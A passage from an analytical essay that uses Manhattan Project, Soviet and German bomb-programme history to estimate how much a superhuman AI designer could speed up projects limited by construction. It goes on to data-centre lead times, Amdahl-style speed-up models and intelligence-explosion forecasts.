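Soviet physicists also didn't trust the stolen answers, which could have contained mistakes or been planted, so they repeated measurements and calculations themselves. There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of how many months this added, but it may have been few, because much of the checking ran alongside the search for uranium.

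Allied scientists had the same difficulty with German research. Popp and colleagues describe a March 1944 letter in which Oppenheimer discussed a German paper that seemed to show how far behind the Germans were, but warned that the ignorance in it might be faked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British project who was passing secrets to the Soviet Union, gave a similar warning about another German paper.

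The Soviet case therefore falls between the scenarios used here. The government was fully committed, but its scientists could not simply build what the documents described. They had also made progress before 1945. According to Ord, they had worked out unaided that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, a point the American programme overlooked for two years, and by 1943 the project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

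Even a government that knows the bomb works and roughly how to build it can take four years if it lacks the materials. This evidence does not, however, give a minimum time for the American project.

### From the Soviet reactor to the first test

The first Soviet bomb test came 445 days after Reactor A started up, whereas the first American test came 293 days after B Reactor did (own calculations). But Reactor A reached its full 100 megawatts in 12 days, according to Diakov, while B Reactor, held back by xenon poisoning, needed about five weeks to reach 90. F Reactor, which benefited from Hanford's earlier experience, took 11 days. This is good evidence that knowing the answers shortens start-up, and it makes the allowance of two to four weeks for a first Hanford reactor with foresight look reasonable.

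Water later corroded the aluminium linings of the reactor's channels and the jackets of its slugs, uranium swelled and broke, and cooling water leaked into the graphite. After each leak the operators stopped the reactor for up to ten hours to dry the graphite with air. By January 1949 the leaks were so frequent that the operators shut the reactor down to replace every lining, and it did not run again until 26 March.

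Some of these faults probably arose because the Soviets departed from the American design. Reactor A's tubes ran vertically rather than horizontally as at Hanford, so Soviet engineers had to solve some problems that the stolen drawings didn't cover. The historian Kate Brown also blames the plant's leaders for cutting corners on training and facilities, and security officials for making workers memorise complicated blueprints and keeping them ignorant of the dangers of the materials they handled. In her account, Soviet plutonium production had accidents from its first day.

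The long shutdown may not have delayed the bomb much. Diakov estimates that the reactor made 16.5 kg of plutonium in 1948, more than twice the amount in the American bomb. That estimate may be too high, because by the usual output rule the reactor would have had to average about 115 megawatts from the day it reached full power (own calculation). But half as much plutonium would still have been enough for one bomb. So the plutonium for the first test had probably formed before the shutdown began, and the delay came from extracting it.

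The slugs stayed in the reactor for about 100 days and then cooled for 30 to 40. If the reactor had run without interruption, the first batch would have been ready for processing by early November 1948 (own calculation). The separation plant started operating in December, and the first plutonium metal followed on 16 April 1949. Hanford delivered its first plutonium to Los Alamos only 38 days after dissolving its first slugs. It shipped a compound, which Los Alamos then made into metal, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, chemical processing seems to account for a good part of the Soviet delay. The separation plant is also the weak point in the calculated American schedule.

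The Soviet irradiation time and cooling period were close to Hanford's. In the early 1950s, reactor A's operators removed most of its uranium after 94 days at full power, with about 170 g of plutonium in each ton (own calculation from Diakov's annual totals). Hanford's wartime target was about 150 g per ton. So the Soviet project found no way to avoid these waits, even though its leaders constantly pressed for more plutonium. This isn't fully independent evidence, because the Soviet engineers may have taken their figures from American practice.

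### Reactors built from a working design

The second Soviet production reactor is a better test of construction time than the first. By September 1948, reactor A was running and the uranium shortage had eased enough for the government to order three more reactors. The first of these, AV-1, was close to B Reactor in size, with 1,996 channels compared with B Reactor's 2,004 tubes. Its planned power was 300 megawatts. Diakov dates the decision to 25 September 1948 and the reactor's start to 5 April 1950, a little over 18 months later (own calculation).

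B Reactor took 21 months from DuPont's contract to first operation. In the middle case with foresight, it would have been loaded and ready to run after 75 weeks, or about 17 months. AV-1 took just under 80 weeks. If B Reactor with foresight had taken as long as AV-1, the first bomb would have come less than a week later than calculated, because the separation plant would still have been nearly the last thing ready (own calculations).

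This agreement is encouraging but partly lucky. AV-1's builders had an existing site with a workforce nearby, which saved them the months that DuPont spent on a camp in the desert. But they worked in a poorer country, and their plans came from a different design bureau from reactor A's. The designers also made improvements, such as a leak detector on every channel, which let operators replace a lining without stopping the reactor. And design work may not have begun on the day of the official decision. Still, AV-1 makes the low case, in which B Reactor is ready 58 weeks after the contract, look very optimistic.

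The next reactors at Hanford took longer to build. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army, ordered two of them in the spring of 1947. *Evolution of the Hanford Graphite Reactor Technology* (Toffer, 1989) gives their start-up dates and dimensions. Both had a graphite core the same size as B Reactor's and the same number of tubes.

| Reactor | Decision | First operation | Months between (own calculation) |
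|---|---|---|---|
| B | December 1942, DuPont's contract | September 1944 | 21 |
| AV-1 (Soviet) | September 1948 | April 1950 | 18 |
| H | Spring 1947 | October 1949 | about 30 |
| DR | Spring 1947 | October 1950 | about 42 |

H and DR had a proven design, a working site next door and years of operating records, yet they took much longer to build than B Reactor. Peacetime conditions probably explain most of the difference. About 12,000 construction workers were living near the site in the summer of 1948, roughly a quarter of the wartime peak (own calculation). They were also building a plutonium finishing plant, 42 waste tanks and more housing.

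The need for DR also faded while it was being built. The name stands for "D Replacement", and the Hanford Site's history says scientists had feared that D Reactor would fail. The graphite in the wartime reactors was swelling and bending their tubes. *Constant Change in the Early Years* (Gerber 1995) recounts that by mid-1947 research on the problem had progressed enough for managers to plan to restart B Reactor, which they had shut down the year before to preserve it. D Reactor's problems were solved at about the time DR started up, and the two reactors ran side by side into the 1960s.

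C Reactor is a better comparison for urgency, because crews built it in 1951 and 1952, after the first Soviet test and during the Korean War. Gerber shows workers still laying its graphite in April 1952, and it started that November, so the last stage took about seven months. At B Reactor, three and a half months passed between the last graphite block and first operation (own calculations). C Reactor was designed for 650 megawatts, so it had more to connect and test. But even with the experience of five earlier Hanford reactors, its builders took longer over this stage than those at B Reactor.

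These reactors show that having a working design doesn't by itself produce a fast schedule. Of all the reactors compared here, only AV-1 went from decision to operation faster than B Reactor, and by less than three months. But they can't show how fast a wartime crew could have built with finished drawings, since nobody was pushing as hard as in 1944.

### Running the same reactors harder

Hanford's operators also learned later, as the Manhattan Project never did, that the wartime reactors could run at much more than 250 megawatts. In April 1949 they began a series of tests to take D Reactor to 330 megawatts. According to Toffer, the three wartime reactors were running at 800 megawatts by late 1956, and their limit was 2,090 megawatts by 1964.

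The largest power increases needed bigger pumps, slugs with a cooling channel through the middle, and other new equipment, but the first increase was modest. B Reactor alone needed the equivalent of 125 days at its planned power to supply the first bomb. At 330 megawatts, this would have taken about 95 days, a month less (own calculation).

This saving belongs under answers and free choice of plant, because the project never found the answer. It would have brought the first bomb forward by only about two weeks in the middle case, since the separation plant would then have been the last thing ready (own calculation). Higher power also carried a risk, because it made the aluminium jackets corrode faster. Hanford had its first burst slug in May 1948 and 115 failures in 1951. A planner in a hurry for one bomb might have accepted that risk.

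### The best case for a German bomb

Germany was in nearly the opposite position from the Soviet Union. It had uranium, a large chemical industry and an early start, but few of the answers. Popp and colleagues examined whether it could have built atomic bombs in time to affect the war. They used the costs, workforce and timing of the Manhattan Project and Germany's V-2 rocket programme to assess whether the most favourable course of events would have been within Germany's means. They did not model a hypothetical German project year by year.

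They rule out a uranium bomb, because enrichment plants like those at Oak Ridge would have been far too large, and easy to bomb. That leaves plutonium. They count the time available from June 1940, when German scientists learned from an American paper that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new, long-lived element, to June 1944, when the Allies landed in Normandy. After that, a few bombs might have come too late to prevent defeat. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce its first four bombs, so a German project would have had about one year for the basic research that had taken the Allies three (own calculation).

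There might have been just enough money and labour. Hanford cost about half as much as the V-2 programme, according to one comparison of the German and American economies. Materials were much harder to obtain.

| Resource | Germany | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium metal | 13.7 tons produced during the whole war | About 200 tons to load one Hanford reactor |
| Heavy water | 180 kg a month with the best process developed | 6,300 kg in a research reactor of only 300 kilowatts |
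| Electricity | 85 billion kilowatt-hours in 1943 | About 270 billion kilowatt-hours a year |
| Labour | 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers on the V-2, taken as an upper limit | 45,000 construction workers at Hanford's peak |

At 180 kg a month, German plants would have needed 35 months to make enough heavy water for that small research reactor, which could have produced less than a quarter of a gram of plutonium a day (own calculations). Germany could have built more heavy-water plants, but Allied aircraft could have bombed them. Germany would probably have had to build a reactor and a separation plant in caverns, which would have been slower and more expensive.

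Germany's gaps in knowledge were just as serious. It had no cyclotron of its own that could make plutonium for study, and its scientists never worked out how a bomb would function. They may have been ahead in one area, because research on naval mines had given them advanced knowledge of how to focus explosives, which would have helped with implosion.

Popp and colleagues conclude that a few German plutonium bombs by mid-1944 would have been "not totally impossible but very unlikely", even if Germany had begun a determined project in mid-1940. They add that Germany never began such a project. Their four-year timetable is deliberately generous, because it assumes no major delays.

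The study can't confirm a minimum time for the Manhattan Project, because its three years of production come from the project's own dates. Those years include time spent waiting for answers, which foresight would remove. With perfect foresight, Germany would also have saved the year set aside for basic research, and four years would have been more than enough on the American schedule.

The shortages would have remained, although foresight might have eased one of them. German scientists chose heavy water because the best graphite they could get absorbed too many neutrons. Popp and colleagues accept that they measured this absorption correctly and attribute it to impurities in the graphite. With perfect foresight, they would have known how to make purer graphite and could have avoided heavy water. But Germany would then have needed a new graphite industry, and loading one reactor of Hanford's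 size would have taken about fifteen times as much uranium metal as Germany produced in the whole war (own calculation).

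## What the case says about superhuman design

A planner with perfect foresight has much in common with an AI system that is far better than any person at physics, chemistry and engineering. Neither would need long to find out what to build. The Manhattan Project therefore gives a rough idea of how much such a system could speed up work that depends on new plant. The argument runs as follows:

1. No designer, however intelligent, can do better than having every correct answer on the first day.
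2. With every correct answer on the first day, the project would still have needed about 128 of its 153 weeks.
3. So a superhuman designer who supplied only answers could have made it only slightly faster.
4. Other projects that have to wait for new plant should face a similar limit.

The argument doesn't cover projects that need little new plant, or AI systems that do more than design things.

### The size of the speed-up

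The speed-up is the original time divided by the new time. It depends only on p, the share of the original time that the answers remove:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p).

In the middle case with answers only, the answers remove 25 of the 153 weeks, so p is about 0.16 and the speed-up is about 1.2. The table gives the results of the formula for all three sets of rules (own calculations).

| Rules | Share of time removed, middle case | Speed-up, middle case | Speed-up, from high case to low case |
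|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16% | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Answers and early commitment | 23% | 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Answers and free choice of plant | 25% | 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.7 |

The share p counts only the weeks that come off the finish date, not all the time that people spent on research.

The formula also assumes that the answers arrive instantly. If an AI system finds them s times as fast as people did, the speed-up is:

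speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer. With answers only, finding the answers twice as fast gives a speed-up of 1.09, ten times as fast gives 1.17, and instantly gives 1.20 (own calculations). These figures assume, as a simplification, that every answer is equally easy to speed up. Still, they suggest that an AI system could provide most of the benefit while far from perfect, and that making it more intelligent after that would add very little.

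The speed-up depends heavily on the starting date. The 35 months exclude about three years of basic research, which bring the total to about 71 months. If a planner had received every answer at the start of that research and the government had acted on them, the bomb would have taken 27 months at the pace of the middle case with early commitment, a speed-up of 2.6 (own calculation). This estimate is generous, because American industry had not yet mobilized for war. Still, superhuman intelligence should help far more with a technology whose basic science is unknown than with one that is ready for engineering.

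Answers might also speed up ordinary projects more than they would have sped up the Manhattan Project, because its leaders had already spent heavily to keep ignorance from causing delays. They built plants before the research was finished and paid for several routes at once. In the earlier illustration based on Conant's letter, backing three routes instead of one saves four months on average. A poorer project that backed only one route would have taken about 170 weeks, so the same answers would have sped it up by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.2 (own calculation). A company that finishes each round of research before starting the next probably has even more to gain.

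### What a planner could do besides supply answers

The claim that no designer can beat perfect foresight is true only for a fixed list of questions. A superhuman designer might find something better than anything the project later found. The rules that allow a free choice of plant are meant to cover this, and they save only about four more weeks, but they include only plants that people later invented. The schedules don't account for a much faster way to make fissile material with the industry of 1942 that nobody has thought of since. Such a method can't be ruled out, though eighty years of work on enrichment and reactors make it less likely than it would be in a young field.

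A superhuman planner could also organise the work better, for instance by ordering Hanford's prefabricated huts a year sooner. The low cases, which assume a good camp, full crews and prompt deliveries, give some idea of what better management might achieve. With early commitment, the low case takes 97 weeks, a speed-up of 1.6.

Persuasion might have been worth more than design, because with a start in January 1942, making decisions earlier saves more time than having the design answers. An AI system that could quickly convince a government would save that time too. But people would need to check its answers until they trusted them, just as the Soviets had to check the documents their spies stole.

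Robots would change the schedule most. Most of the time that remains under perfect foresight went on construction, and robots need no barracks, don't quit and can work every shift. Suppose they had finished every building and every bomb part on the first day. In the middle case, loading the reactor, irradiating and cooling the slugs, separating the plutonium and assembling the bomb would still have taken 32 weeks:

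153 ÷ 32 = 4.8.

Even with instant construction, the project would have been about five times as fast, not a hundred times (own calculation). Robots could have sped it up further by building more reactors, but in 1942 somebody would first have had to build the robots, and somebody would still have had to mine and refine the uranium for each reactor.

### Real AI systems have to test their designs

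An actual AI system doesn't have perfect foresight. Its designs are predictions, and some fail. Protein design is a good example, because a laboratory can check each design fairly cheaply. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, laboratory tests found evidence that the designs bound to all five chosen target molecules.

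Most of the individual designs did not bind. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 35 of 322 did (10.9%), even though specialised models had supplied the sequences and picked which candidates to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a 19% success rate, though the targets may have differed in difficulty. GPT-6 did much better at altering proteins that already worked. When it redesigned the binding parts of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 of the 182 new versions bound (70%).

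A planner with perfect foresight would have scored 100%. How much time that would save depends on whether tests can run in parallel. If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests one at a time would need about nine attempts on average to find one that works, while a laboratory that tests 26 at once has a 95% chance of finding at least one (own calculations). So if a biologist can test designs in parallel, a low success rate may cost some money but cause almost no delay.

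The builders of Hanford could not have put up 26 reactors to see which one ran, because that would have taken years. The xenon problem came to light only after B Reactor was built. For projects like this, an AI system that is right nine times out of ten may be much less useful than one that is always right, because a single mistake in a finished plant can mean months of rebuilding. DuPont's spare tubes suggest that it is easier to leave a margin for whatever the designer has missed.

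Even an extremely capable system would need some experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes an "Embodied Bottleneck". An AI system might propose a new physical law or biological mechanism at digital speed, but confirming it takes as long as the chemistry or the moving of heavy objects takes. Some systems, such as the weather and new organisms, are too complicated to simulate accurately for long. How much this matters depends on whether AI systems trained on human writing need contact with the physical world to form new concepts, which Genewein and colleagues leave open.

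Genewein and colleagues are more confident about the limits on manufacturing. They write that developments that require physical manipulation, such as better chips, "cannot be sped up arbitrarily". But they leave robotics forecasts out of their report and treat the size of nearly every obstacle as an open research question.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land. He argues that extra intelligence helps a project only until something else runs short, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that could limit its usefulness: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics.

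Amodei imagines millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. They could also order materials and direct people, so they could do more than supply answers. He expects factors other than intelligence to limit these systems severely at first, but he expects the systems to find ways around many of those limits over time. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world in days and the idea that they would add little.

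His most optimistic claims concern discovery rather than construction. He thinks that more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as often, because many of those discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Oak Ridge was also late to use thermal diffusion, though seeing its value sooner would have brought the uranium bomb forward by only a few weeks.

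Critics of the essay think Amodei underestimates AI's ability to get around limits. They say he seems to imagine systems only somewhat better than the best people, when AI might keep improving far beyond that. They also doubt anyone can be sure a limit is unavoidable when AI could think about it more than humanity has ever thought about any subject. Some expect robots alone to speed up physical experiments at least tenfold.

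Hanford partly supports these critics. The step in the schedule most nearly fixed by nature was the wait for radioactive iodine to decay, which took only about five weeks. Builders spent far longer waiting for pipefitters, beds and steel. A sufficiently able planner could in principle get round such shortages, but this usually meant first building or setting up something else, such as huts, training schemes or rolling mills, which also took time. The critics' case is therefore stronger over ten years than over two.

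In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones turns Amodei's idea into a formal model. He divides research into tasks and considers what share of them machines can do, how good machines are at those tasks, and how badly a slow task holds up the rest. He uses the harmonic mean, an average that low values dominate, as a typical case to represent this last effect. He cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that found roughly this pattern in the median field.

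Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive. Then progress speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − 1/3)² = 2.25.

This is the speed-up formula squared. Removing a third of the work gives a factor of 1.5. Spending the money saved on the remaining tasks gives another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25 (own derivation). If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need microscopes, buildings or particle accelerators, the total is 1.44.

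The extra gain from moving money would have been much smaller at Hanford, where all the money freed by dropping the Oak Ridge plants would have saved only about four weeks. The unsquared formula is the better guide for a project like that.

In Jones's model, the speed of progress depends most on how many tasks AI can take over. If infinitely productive AI took over a quarter of the research tasks that people now do, progress would be up to 4 times as fast. If it took over 90% of them, progress would be up to 225 times as fast. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics. His model doesn't include construction times or the order of the tasks, so it can't be used to estimate how soon any of this would happen.

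### Data centres and chip factories

The nearest present-day equivalents of Hanford are the plants that AI runs on. Progress in AI depends partly on computing power, which comes from chips in large data centres, so slow construction could hold back AI as well as whatever AI designs. The figures below are the research group Epoch AI's estimates of how long these plants take to build, from *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

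| Plant | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| Very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| New advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Better chip designs would barely shorten most of these delays. The machines for upgrading a chip factory take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and permits can add years to a new one. If perfect foresight saved the same 16% of the time as in the Manhattan Project, a new chip factory that takes four and a half years would be ready about nine months sooner (own calculation). The saving could well be smaller, since a company building another factory already knows most of what it needs to know.

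Urgency seems to make more difference than superhuman design. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days without a superhuman designer. Epoch AI would have expected a project of that size to take about two years, or six times as long (own calculation), though xAI began with an existing factory building.

Larger sites take longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to a capacity of one gigawatt, enough electricity for about a million American homes. The shortest time, 12 months, is xAI's own projection for its second Colossus site. B Reactor, the first at Hanford, took a similar 12.5 months from breaking ground to loading its first fuel slug. Epoch AI's dates are approximate because it works from permits and satellite images, and by default assumes that a building starts running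 150 days after its roof is finished.

Long construction times do not necessarily mean slow growth. By late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites were going from empty land to operation in under two years. Yet the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Companies can manage this because they start the next, bigger site long before the last is finished. These rates imply that computing capacity per unit of power rose by about 40% a year at the record sites (own calculation), presumably mostly because of better chips, while the rest of the growth in computing capacity came from building more.

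Construction time therefore matters most when demand rises suddenly. If an AI system became superhuman next month, it would have to rely for a year or more on plants already under construction. American AI data centres alone will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the country's average power generation. Meeting a sudden tenfold rise in demand would mean waiting for new power plants as well as chips.

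*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with a quantity it calls physical headroom, which is the computing capacity available when software progress alone would have produced human-level AI, divided by the capacity that such AI needs. If the headroom is 2, human-level AI arrives on time, but a shortage of capacity then delays superintelligence. If it is 0.75, the shortage delays both. The numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the model behaves, so they don't predict which will happen.

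### Software needs little new plant

The comparison with Hanford is weakest for software. A better algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as it is finished, so there may be no construction on the critical path. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that was converted from one programming language to another in under two weeks with AI assistance, and an AI proof about the equations of fluid flow. For work like this, p can be close to 1. Removing 90% of the time makes the work 10 times faster, and removing 99% makes it 100 times faster.

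This exception is important because AI research is largely software. An AI system that improved AI software could produce a better system, which could improve the software again. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares this feedback loop with two slower ones.

| What AI improves | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone accelerates progress |
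|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

These probabilities are Forethought's rough estimates, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The slowest loop, in which robots build factories and more robots, is the most likely to keep accelerating, because doubling the number of robots should at least double their output. Software progress may not keep accelerating, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

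Software progress also has some physical limits. Researchers test new ideas by training models, and Genewein and colleagues expect that even very fast digital researchers will have to wait for larger and larger experiments. But an existing data centre can run those experiments, whereas DuPont had to build a reactor before it could learn about xenon.

### One bomb and compounding growth

The schedules for the Manhattan Project measure the time to a single finished object, which may be the wrong measure for an economy in which plants help to build more plants. The plutonium from a reactor did not help build the next reactor, but a factory that makes robots can make the robots for a second factory.

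Small speed-ups matter much more when growth compounds. A hypothetical industry that doubles its capacity in each 24-month round of construction completes five rounds in ten years and grows 32-fold. A speed-up of 1.2 shortens each round to 20 months, so the industry completes six rounds and grows 64-fold. If the first round takes 24 months but each round improves the methods of construction, making the next 1.2 times as fast, the industry completes nine rounds in ten years and grows 512-fold (own calculations).

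If rounds kept shrinking like that, the industry would complete infinitely many of them within 12 years, which is impossible. Something has to stop the shrinking, such as the time concrete takes to set or the supply of some metal. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) suggests that the final limits may be a long way off, estimating that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using solar energy captured on Earth. The industry may well reach a limit on the speed of each round before it reaches this limit on total production.

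Hanford gives mixed evidence about compounding. The second and third reactors reached full power much faster than the first but took as long to build. By 1964, improvements had raised the power limit for all three to more than eight times what DuPont had planned (own calculation). So although knowing the answers in advance would have brought the first bomb forward by only a sixth of the schedule, better engineering eventually multiplied what the same plant could produce.

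How fast AI could make physical industry grow is therefore a separate question, and few people have studied it in detail. Denain and Ho (2026) point out in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that people who expect AI to deliver molecular machines or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a few years have usually thought hard about how good the AI will be, but not about how hard those things are to build. They want researchers to work out detailed engineering routes to particular technologies, then ask how much sooner AI could complete them, for example by comparing AI systems that work at human speed with systems a hundred times as fast.

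Denain and Ho suggest starting with AI that only matches top human experts, because more intelligent systems could also build whatever a billion of these could build in a few years. That approach gives a minimum for what superhuman AI could do, while perfect foresight gives a maximum for what answers alone could do. Using both on the same technology would narrow the range, although no calculation of this kind can allow for inventions nobody has imagined.

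The only public example they know of is Damon Binder's study of energy after the arrival of human-level AI. Binder designed a simple solar power system that robots could build and found that it could double in size within weeks, far faster than anything in the history of Hanford or data centres. But his calculation assumes an economy that already has plenty of robot labour. Human workers and existing suppliers would first have to do most of the work of building the robot factories, and the Manhattan Project is probably a better guide to how long that would take.
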